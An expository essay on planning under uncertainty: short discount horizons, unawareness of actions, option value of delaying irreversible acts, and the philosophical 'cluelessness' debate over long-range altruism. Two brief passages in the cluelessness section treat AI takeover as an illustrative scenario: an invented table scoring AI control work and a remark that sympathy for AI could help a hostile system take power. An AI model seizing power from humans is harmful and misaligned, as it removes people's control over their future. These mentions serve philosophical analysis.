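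Planning ten times as far ahead can make the error from an incomplete model a hundred times as large. Suppose a machine earns $1 a day and has a 0.1% chance each day of breaking down for good, but its owner thinks it will never break down. With a discount factor of 0.9, she values the machine at $10 when it is worth $9.91, so she is wrong by 9 cents. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes her horizon ten times as long, she values it at $100 when it is worth $90.99, so she is wrong by about $9.

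The standard upper bound on errors from planning with an inaccurate model grows as 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when it is 0.99. The proof in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains the square. A mistake about where one action leads can distort the agent's estimate of all later rewards, which can total up to 1/(1 − γ) times the largest single reward. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the error by 1/(1 − γ) again.

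### Planning less far than one cares about

An agent can care about the distant future and still plan as if it did not. Jiang and colleagues call the discount factor that measures success γ_eval, and let the agent plan with a smaller one, γ. If R is the largest possible reward and the agent has observed each action in each state n times, then with high probability it loses at most

R(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(L/2n)

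compared with the best policy. L depends mainly on how many policies the agent is in effect choosing among. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. The second is the cost of an inaccurate model, and it rises with γ. The total is usually smallest somewhere in between, and more data moves that point towards γ_eval.

The formula is too loose for choosing a horizon in practice. At a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100R, so a bound is useful only if it is below that. In a problem with ten states and two actions, getting the bound below 100R would take more than 100,000 observations of each action in each state. The formula explains why a shorter horizon might help, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

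Jiang and colleagues compare planning too far ahead to *overfitting* in statistics. A curve with many bends can pass through every point in a small, noisy data set yet predict new points worse than a simpler curve that misses some of the old ones. An agent with a discount factor of 0 always takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so only one policy can look best to it, whatever its model of where actions lead. As the discount factor rises, more policies could look best under some model. With ten states and two actions, the number eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. An agent with little data is then likely to choose a policy that fits chance patterns in that data.

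To test this, they generated 1,000 random decision processes with ten states and two actions, and measured success with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent learned its model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. On average, the best discount factor for planning was between 0.4 and 0.65, which meant looking no more than about three steps ahead, even though the agent's success depended on rewards a hundred steps away. The best discount factor rose as the agent got more data.

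These problems probably favoured short horizons. Each action could lead to any of five states chosen at random, so a bad move seldom had lasting consequences. But the same pattern appeared in a harder test, where a program searched for valuable rocks on a map by simulating possible futures. An intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

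An agent can estimate a suitable horizon from its own data. It builds a model from part of the data, makes plans with several different discount factors, and checks which plan does best according to a model built from the rest. In the experiments, this method did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data. However, it works only for errors that show up in the remaining data. If something is missing from all the data, both models will leave it out.

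Recent work on *world models*, programs that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to actions, also finds that planning further ahead can worsen performance. *HaM-World* (2026) tested one such model on four control tasks and found that the best planning horizon for each was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the model's usual six, and planning took more than three times as long. Six steps can be enough because the system carries out only the first step of each plan before observing the result and planning again.

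Better prediction does not guarantee better planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst of the three at reaching distant goals. One possible reason is that extreme actions scored best under that version, and the planner penalised overshooting only at the end of the plan. The versions also differed in how much of the past they used, so three are too few to identify the cause.

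Planning only a short way ahead sometimes loses nothing, even when the distant future matters. *How long is long enough?* (2024), on energy storage, defines a *forecast horizon* as a planning period so long that no later prices could change the best decision now. If a battery's owner should sell all its stored energy tomorrow evening whatever happens afterwards, next week's prices make no difference to what she should do this morning, because the battery will be emptied before then. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) similarly defines an effective horizon beyond which even perfect information adds no profit.

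### Actions the agent has not discovered

The agents above knew all their available actions and were wrong only about the results. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study an agent that knows its list of actions may be incomplete, like someone learning a video game without instructions. The agent has an extra action, "explore", which may reveal a new action and otherwise changes nothing. A player explores by trying other buttons, and a mathematician by thinking about new ways to attack a problem.

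Let D(t) be the chance that the agent's tth attempt reveals a missing action, if there is one to find and all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that the agent is still missing it after T attempts is

(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(T))

When the chances of discovery are small, the probability that the agent has still not found the action is roughly e^(−s), where s is the sum of those chances. This probability approaches zero only if s grows without limit. If s levels off, the probability stays above zero, so the agent may never find the action, however long it explores.

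| Chance of discovery on attempt t | Still missing after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Always 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |

The first row is an example from the paper. Its agent starts with a 25% chance of success, far better than the agent in the last row, but its chances shrink so fast that it has a 50% chance of never finding the action. The agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how large a reward it would bring, but neither fact helps it find the action, just as knowing that a proof would earn a million-dollar prize doesn't help someone find the proof.

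Halpern and colleagues proved for the general case that if the sum grows without limit, the agent can learn to behave almost as well as if it had known every action from the start, even if it doesn't know how many are missing. They also proved that no method can guarantee this if the sum levels off.

Learning may still take far too long. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020) gives the condition for learning in a reasonable (polynomial) time, which is that the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts. The second row of the table just meets this condition, since cutting the risk of missing the action to a tenth of its value takes ten times as many attempts. If the sum grew only like the logarithm of the logarithm, cutting the risk to 1% would take about 10^43 attempts.

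Their method also determines when to stop exploring. In a problem with one state, an agent that accepts a 5% overall risk of failure explores until the chances of discovery on each attempt add up to ln 80, or about 4.4. If every attempt has a 1% chance, that takes 439 attempts.

To use this rule, the agent needs to know its chances of discovery. That is realistic for a helicopter, whose controls have a limited range that a program can test at random, but much less so for new kinds of proof. A hundred failed attempts at a proof might mean that nothing is left to find or that the agent is searching in the wrong way. An agent that overestimates its chances of discovery will stop too soon.

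The guarantee is also weak where mistakes are permanent. It compares the agent with the best average reward that any policy could achieve from the worst possible starting state. If one possible state is permanent breakdown, in which the agent earns nothing, that average is zero, so an agent that breaks down on the first day still meets the standard. Rong and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting a robot become aware of an action through simulation. Their humanoid robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in several ways. Simulated falls do no damage, but the simulation may leave out something that would make the real robot fall.

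### The value of delaying an irreversible act

If an act is irreversible, an agent may do better to wait until it knows more. Two economists developed this idea in Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam. Nobody yet knows whether the plants in the valley are useful in medicine, but researchers will find out before the second of two periods. With invented figures in millions of dollars:

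| | First period | Second period if the plants are useful (30%) | Second period if they are not (70%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Never build | 40 | 160 | 10 | 95 |
| Wait, then choose | 40 | 160 (keep the valley) | 50 (build) | 123 |

If a government compares only building now, worth 100, with never building, worth 95, it will build. But waiting is worth 123, because the government can then choose the better use in each case.

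Arrow and Fisher's *quasi-option value* is the part of this that comes from learning. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines it as the expected value of the best choice minus the best expected value. In the second period, a government that has learned about the plants can expect 0.3 × 160 + 0.7 × 50 = 83. One that chooses without learning can expect at most 55, from keeping the valley, so the quasi-option value is 28. It can't be negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns, and it doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

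Fisher argued that this equals the option value used in the theory of investment, but Traeger (2013) showed in *What's the Option?* that the two differ. The investment version is the gain from being able to wait, compared with the best now-or-never choice. In this example, that gain is 123 − 100 = 23. Both versions favour waiting here, but a government that confused them could misjudge how much to pay for a delay.

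The government doesn't need to know what researchers might find, because the 30% could cover any discovery that would make the valley worth 160, including uses nobody has thought of, much like the column for the unforeseen in a policy-maker's decision table. But the discovery has to come in time. The OECD's chapter *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if it will not resolve the ignorance. If nobody studies the plants, keeping the valley is worth only 95, and the government should build now.

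### What a taste for flexibility reveals

The government's calculation starts from a list of possible outcomes, whereas Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, infers possibilities from an agent's choices. Suppose a woman is choosing a menu today for a dinner several months away, and she will pick a dish from it on the night. She prefers a menu with both fish and chicken to a menu with either one alone. If she were certain which dish she would want, the other would add nothing, so she is acting as if she might want either.

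Kreps proved that this works in general if the agent's choices meet two conditions. A longer menu must never be worse than a shorter one that it contains, and a dish that adds nothing to a short menu must add nothing when the menu grows longer. The agent then acts as if she had a list S of possible future tastes and valued each menu x by the formula

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s)

where the maximum is over the dishes b on the menu and the sum is over the tastes s in S. Suppose fish is worth 3 and chicken 1 under one taste, while fish is worth 1 and chicken 2 under another. The fish menu is worth 3 + 1 = 4, the chicken menu 1 + 2 = 3, and the menu with both 3 + 2 = 5.

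*Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes how Kreps later applied this to unforeseen contingencies. He asked what behaviour would show "a self-aware inability to predict all future contingencies", and answered that it would be a wish to keep some freedom of choice even after planning for everything one can foresee. Suppose the woman has decided what she will eat if it is hot and what she will eat if it is cold, and she can think of no other relevant circumstances. If she would still pay for a longer menu, she must suspect that something else could matter.

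In this way an agent can act sensibly on a suspicion it cannot put into words. But an observer should be careful about inferring such a suspicion from the woman's choice of menu, because she would make the same choice if she were only unsure how hungry she would be, which is a known unknown. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, take no position on whether such an agent fails to foresee anything. The woman may have foreseen every way she could feel about the dishes without foreseeing the events that would make her feel that way.

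Her choices may also fit more than one list of tastes. If she prefers longer menus to shorter ones, she could later have one favourite dish and like the others equally, or she could have a strict ranking. Dekel and colleagues solve this by adding lotteries to the menus, such as a coin toss between fish and chicken. Some lotteries are useful to one kind of person and not to the other, so her choices identify a single list, provided her future tastes follow the usual rules of expected value.

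Choosing a short menu also doesn't prove that an agent expects no surprises. A person may prefer one because she fears temptation or finds a long menu hard to think about. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models another reason, which is that someone may later judge her choice against the best option available. A manager who expects to answer for every missed opportunity may prefer to have fewer opportunities.

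### When a short horizon is the mistake

Some goals require many steps that bring no reward. Suppose a student would give up 1 unit of income a year for ten years of training and then gain 3 units a year for thirty years. At a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the training is worth about 61 units. At 0.65, the top of the range that worked best in Jiang and colleagues' random problems, it is worth −2.7, and the student would never start. Making a new plan every year would not help, because each year the student would again face ten years of costs and give almost no weight to the gains that follow.

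Long-lived equipment creates a similar problem. *Which model features matter?* (2020) compares models of the European power system that minimise costs over the whole period to 2050 with models that minimise them one period at a time. Their results were similar when the carbon price was high. When the price rose slowly, the choice of horizon was crucial, and a one-period model used coal for 10% to 20% of energy demand from 2035 onwards. However, the researchers gave the whole-period models the correct future carbon prices, an advantage no real planner has.

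Waiting means giving up early benefits, which can make it the worse choice. If the dam in the earlier example earned 80 in the first period instead of 50, building now would be worth 130 and waiting still only 123. The quasi-option value would still be 28, but the government should build at once. Acting and waiting can also both be irreversible. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids irrecoverable spending but allows more irreversible warming. Trying to keep options open does not settle such a case, because each choice closes some of them.

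Frequent replanning is the best argument for a short horizon, but it helps only if the agent notices an error while it can still do something about it. A robot that checks its position after every step can correct for a slipping wheel. The man with the driveway could have checked his progress every evening and still not learned about the regulations until an inspector told him, because nothing he could see on the site conflicted with his model. He would have been safer if he had left the concrete until last and placed the house so that the driveway could still go somewhere else.

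## Whether unforeseen consequences undermine long-range altruistic plans

A robot with a poor model of the world can plan a few steps at a time and correct most of its mistakes as it goes. This won't work for people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone their acts affect, including those who will live thousands of years from now. A shorter horizon would leave out most of what they care about.

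In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who kills everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Everyday acts can also have hidden effects on this scale. Delaying a stranger for a minute may change which child he later conceives, and that child could have millions of descendants. Lenman used such effects to argue against *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If that view were true, people could hardly ever tell which act was right. Philosophers call this predicament *cluelessness*.

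Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many of these unforeseeable effects need not affect our decisions. Suppose a man wonders whether to help a stranger across the road. Helping might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking on, and he has exactly the same grounds for expecting either. These possibilities cancel in expectation, so he can decide by the foreseeable effects. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*.

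A donor who pays for mosquito nets is in a harder position. The nets save children from malaria, but they may also change how fast a population grows. The donor has some reasons to think the later effects will be good, such as a stronger economy, and some to think they will be bad, such as pressure on farmland. These reasons are not symmetrical, so she cannot assume they have equal weight, and she may have no idea how to weigh them, a problem called *complex cluelessness*.

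### The unawareness argument

The donor has at least thought of population growth. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about *effective altruism*, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, adds the effects that she has never thought of. He developed the argument in a series of posts in 2025 and restated it in June 2026 with three premises:

- *Normative*: an impartial altruist is justified in preferring one act to another only if she has reason to expect that an ideal reasoner with her evidence would give it the higher expected value.
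- *Conceptual*: if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason to favour either act, and no reason to call them equal. The two acts are then *incomparable*.
- *Empirical*: because of unawareness, people's understanding of the total consequences of their acts is always that coarse.

He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial altruistic grounds. The first premise requires only that the altruist's reasons favour one act on balance, not that the altruist be certain or make a calculation. The conclusion does not affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty, compassion or loyalty to a friend.

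DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives two reasons for the third premise. First, the possibilities people have thought of are probably a biased sample. Someone who likes to act may think mostly of ways in which acting helps, while a cautious person thinks of ways in which it goes wrong. People's interests, friends and what they happen to read also affect which possibilities occur to them, and nobody knows the net direction of these biases. Second, even the possibilities people have thought of are vague. "Benevolent humans settle other planets" covers an enormous number of histories, some far better than others.

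### Better on every admissible function

DiGiovanni represents this vagueness with a set of probability functions instead of one, much as Weatherson did in reply to Belot. A function is *admissible* if the agent's evidence and standards of reasoning do not rule it out. Each admissible function gives an act an expected value, and the set of these values is the act's *imprecise expected value*. One act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible function. The *maximality rule* then permits an act if no alternative is better than it.

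Suppose a foundation can open some clinics or do nothing, and only two functions are admissible. With invented numbers:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the clinics | +5 | −3 |
| Open the clinics and receive a bonus of 1 | +6 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The two functions rank opening the clinics and doing nothing in opposite orders, so neither option is better than the other. The options are not equally good either. If they were, adding the bonus would make opening the clinics better than doing nothing, but the clinics with the bonus still score lower on the second function. Opening the clinics with the bonus is better than opening them without it, because it scores 1 higher on both functions.

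Averaging the columns would give the clinics +1 and resolve the question. DiGiovanni objects that averaging is as arbitrary as choosing one of the functions, because the evidence supports equal weights no more than it supports that choice.

His own example is work on *AI control*, methods for preventing AI systems from doing harm even if their aims are bad. He made up the numbers to show how the answer can change:

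| Outcome | Change in its probability | Value on function 1 | Value on function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes power from humans and settles space | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans settle space | +1.0 points | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans settle space | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Expected effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The two functions differ only in how much weight they give to the better and worse versions of a future under benevolent humans. This difference makes the work good under one function and bad under the other, even though it succeeds in making an AI takeover less likely in both cases.

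However, invented numbers cannot show that the second function is reasonable. If a careful person could rule it out, the work would be better than doing nothing. The conclusion therefore depends on how wide the set of admissible functions should be. Mogensen (2019) had already argued in *Maximal cluelessness* that if indirect effects are as important and inscrutable as they seem, the maximality rule conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed.

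### Disputes about how much people can foresee

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today. They accept that most effects become unpredictable, but think some acts can change which of several lasting conditions the world ends up in. Extinction is the clearest example of such a condition because it is permanent. They also doubt that the set of admissible probability functions is very wide. According to a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they think no reasonable set includes a function on which efforts to reduce the risk from AI save only 0.001 lives per $100.

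In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney tested how long such an effect must last by comparing two ways of spending $1 million. The good done by spending it on public health counts as 1 unit. Spending it on preventing extinction raises the probability that civilisation survives by p, which Tarsney puts at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In each later year there is a chance r that some event makes this difference irrelevant, such as a catastrophe that would have destroyed civilisation anyway. The remaining effect after t years is therefore p × e^(−rt).

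If civilisation stays on Earth and produces v units of value a year, the spending on extinction is worth

∫ p × v × e^(−rt) dt = pv/r

With v at 600,000, pv is 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so preventing extinction is the better use of the money only if r is below that figure. If civilisation instead spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time, and r can be much higher:

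| | Preventing extinction wins if r is below | Time for half the effect to fade at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation stays on Earth | 0.000000012 a year | 58 million years |
| Civilisation spreads through space | 0.000135 a year | 5,100 years |

Nobody knows r, and averaging over its possible values favours the distant future. In the second scenario, the value of preventing extinction is roughly (0.000135/r)⁴ units. Suppose someone thinks there is a 99% chance that r is 0.001, which makes the spending almost worthless, and a 1% chance that it is 0.00001, which makes the spending worth about 33,000 units. On average, the spending would be worth more than 300 units. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong to anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

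Tarsney's model is a good answer to the worry that effects fade, but it does not answer DiGiovanni's objection, because it assumes that the money makes extinction less likely and that survival is good. If the money might equally well raise the risk, perhaps by making companies complacent, nobody can say whether p is positive or negative. If p is negative, an effect that fades slowly would make the harm last longer.

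Greaves and MacAskill themselves give a reason to worry about the direction of an effect. They suggest that people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would not have thought of bringing the scientific revolution forward. Altruists today may be missing something just as important. Keeping options open, which helped in the example of the dam, does not obviously avoid this problem, because saving money and doing research also have unforeseen effects.

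Many effective altruists answer that unforeseen effects cancel in expectation, as in Greaves's simple cases. In August 2026 the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, published a set of replies to DiGiovanni, listed in its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). In one reply, Michael Dickens imagines a woman who has two hidden piles of heavy objects and asks him which is heavier. He might think of weak reasons for either answer, but he finds it sensible to treat the piles as equal in expected weight.

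DiGiovanni objects that discoveries break the symmetry. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of conscious AI systems, then realises that public sympathy might help a hostile system to take over. She has learned something about the possibilities she had missed, but she can hardly say how much more pessimistic she should now be about the rest. This does not show that she was wrong to expect balance before the discovery, since a credence of one half in heads also changes when the coin lands. But altruists have made many such discoveries, so they now know something about the possibilities they have missed. Awareness Reflection does not restore the symmetry, because many different credences satisfy it.

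Another reply is that people's best guesses need only be slightly better than chance. Dickens points out that forecasters predict political events without listing every possibility, and that mathematicians often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. He thinks accuracy declines gradually between such questions and the far future, with no sharp cutoff. In an earlier post, *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni argues that success at forecasting politics does not settle how precise credences should be in unfamiliar areas.

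DiGiovanni has the stronger argument in this exchange. Forecasters predicting borders 25 years ahead barely beat a simple baseline, and they could at least check their predictions. Nobody has ever checked a guess about the total consequences of an act. Such guesses could even do worse than chance if the possibilities that come to mind most easily differ systematically from the ones that matter.

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell (2026) proposes a starting point that needs no track record, which is that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run. He thinks it would be absurd, for example, to regard a nuclear war as no more likely to turn out badly than well. Marc Moffett gives a reason to expect this link in particular cases, such as education. The benefits of education should tend to last because it helps people learn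 more, notice mistakes and see new options, and because people generally try to avoid disasters that would harm them.

The nuclear example is persuasive, and one justified comparison is enough to refute the claim that there are none. But the example is much less help to a donor choosing between two good charities. A commenter on Chappell's post also pointed out that what is good for humans has often been bad for farmed animals. Even if visible and hidden effects are linked, that link may be only one of many considerations the donor doesn't know how to weigh.

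Dickens also argues that DiGiovanni's reasoning would make ordinary decisions impossible, because a man about to eat a sandwich cannot list every way it might kill him. DiGiovanni replies that people understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely. The Good-Turing rule supports this reply, since someone who has safely eaten thousands of sandwiches has good evidence that the next one won't kill him in an unforeseen way, but no one has a similar record of complete futures.

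This leaves a difference of degree, and it is hard to say where justified preferences stop. Jim Buhler explores this in a short story about a train whose stations represent increasingly realistic choices. The first is whether to press a button certain to wipe out humanity, and a later one is whether to try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. His two characters get off well before that later station, though neither can say exactly where they should have. Buhler thinks critics would do best to look for a real choice before the point where preferences become arbitrary.

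West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, is more optimistic. He treats unawareness as unfinished thinking, where a person may know all the relevant facts but not have had time to work out what they imply. On this model, she can estimate how much she is missing and think for longer if it is too much. The model fits the chess player who overlooks a checkmate, but it fits the medieval altruist less well because he lacked facts and concepts that more thinking would probably not have supplied.

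### Disputes about what justifies a choice

Other critics could accept DiGiovanni's whole view of human foresight and still reject his conclusion. In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents* (2020), David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen separate the question of which act is best from that of which way of deciding is rational. They argue that it can be rational to decide by *heuristics*, simple rules that leave out some information, even when these rules ignore long-run effects. An agent with little data can do better with a simple rule than with an elaborate model, for much the same reason that a short planning horizon can work better than a long one.

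DiGiovanni answers that a rule gives an impartial reason for an act only if there is some reason to think the rule tracks the act's total consequences. Some defenders rightly say that a simple argument, taken separately, is more reliable because it has fewer steps that could be wrong, but the effects it leaves out could together matter more. Suppose an act has one direct effect, worth 10 with a probability of 90%, and a thousand indirect effects, each worth 10 or −10 with a probability of 1%. The direct effect contributes 9 to the expected value, while the indirect ones together could contribute anything from −100 to 100. To ignore the indirect effects, the agent needs grounds for thinking that they roughly cancel.

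Thorstad and Mogensen still offer a good defence of people who use simple rules in everyday life, since nobody can be blamed for failing to do an impossible calculation. DiGiovanni can accept this defence, because he asks whether the altruist has grounds to call one act better than another, not whether she is permitted to act.

A different objection to the conceptual premise is that an agent with incomparable options can be exploited. Suppose a woman has a ticket to the mountains and finds it incomparable with a ticket to the beach, even if either comes with an extra dollar. She agrees to swap the mountain ticket and a dollar for the beach ticket, since she does not prefer what she has. For the same reason, she then agrees to swap the beach ticket for the mountain ticket without the dollar. She now has her original ticket and one dollar less. Johan Gustafsson defends arguments of this kind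 in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

She can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second swap, which her preferences allow. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. DiGiovanni finds that assumption less plausible than his own premises, and he is probably right, since it requires her to ignore a fact she could use to avoid losing money. Even if she had to rank the tickets to protect herself, that would not be evidence about which holiday was better.

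Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects to the maximality rule. If a thousand probability functions in the set favour an act and one opposes it, the rule treats the act the same as if they were evenly divided. Since the boundary of the set is vague, the verdict may depend on whether someone includes that one function. Vinding suggests that justification comes in degrees, and considers comparing acts by the midpoints of their ranges of expected value.

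The judge Jesse Clifton pointed out a drawback, which Vinding illustrated with four functions. Background Z is something that will happen whichever act the agent chooses:

| | Expected values on the four functions | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Act B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| A with background Z | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with background Z | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

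A has the higher midpoint alone, but B has the higher one once the same background is added to both. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable, because the background affects what the agent can expect overall. His reply is hard to believe if the agent only wants to know which act does more good, since her choice doesn't affect the background. His criticism of the maximality rule is still strong.

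Elliott Thornley accepts the rule but uses it to argue against the conclusion. Suppose an agent is so clueless about some claim X that the admissible probabilities run from below 1% to above 99%. She can take a gamble that saves 100 lives if X is true, take a gamble that saves 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain option on every probability function, because each saves less than one life in expectation at one end of the range. But she can toss a fair coin to decide which gamble to take. This saves 50 lives in expectation whatever the probability of X, so it beats the certain option on every function.

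Thornley's example shows that the three premises do not rule out every justified preference. He also argues that an act can be wrong if it is not the best on any admissible function, because some random mixture of other acts then beats it. He advises altruists to choose an act that is the sole best on at least one function, which in practice could mean following their own best guess.

Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that Thornley won first prize among 76 entries in the EA Forum's competition, but that the judges had not changed their minds significantly. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, so their verdict is not an independent test of the argument. But Clifton gives a good reason. An act that is best on one function may be terrible on another, so being best on one is very weak support for the act, and he would not let that support override other moral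 views.

Another proposal, *bracketing*, is to decide by the consequences one is not clueless about. A competition entrant writing as Impartial Partially defends a version that starts with individuals. If a donor can tell that a mosquito net will make some child better off but is clueless about how it affects everyone else, only the child's interest counts for or against the net.

This proposal fits the idea that altruism is concern for particular people and not for a sum. Its weakness is that the result can depend on how the donor divides up the consequences. If she can also foresee that the child will grow up to eat meat, the animals he eats have a clear interest against the donation. The judges liked the proposal but doubted that it would give much guidance, because a net probably helps some people in the far future and harms others.

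Finally, Crisford (2026), in *A case for ignoring unawareness*, considers a pragmatic reply. If DiGiovanni is right, an altruist has no good reason to choose any act over another, so she may as well assume he is wrong and carry on. This would work if impartial altruism were her only reason to act. But suppose her plan to help the distant future requires her to break a promise to her sister. If she cannot tell whether the plan does more good than harm, she should keep the promise. Ignoring DiGiovanni's argument would make her miss this reason to abandon the plan.
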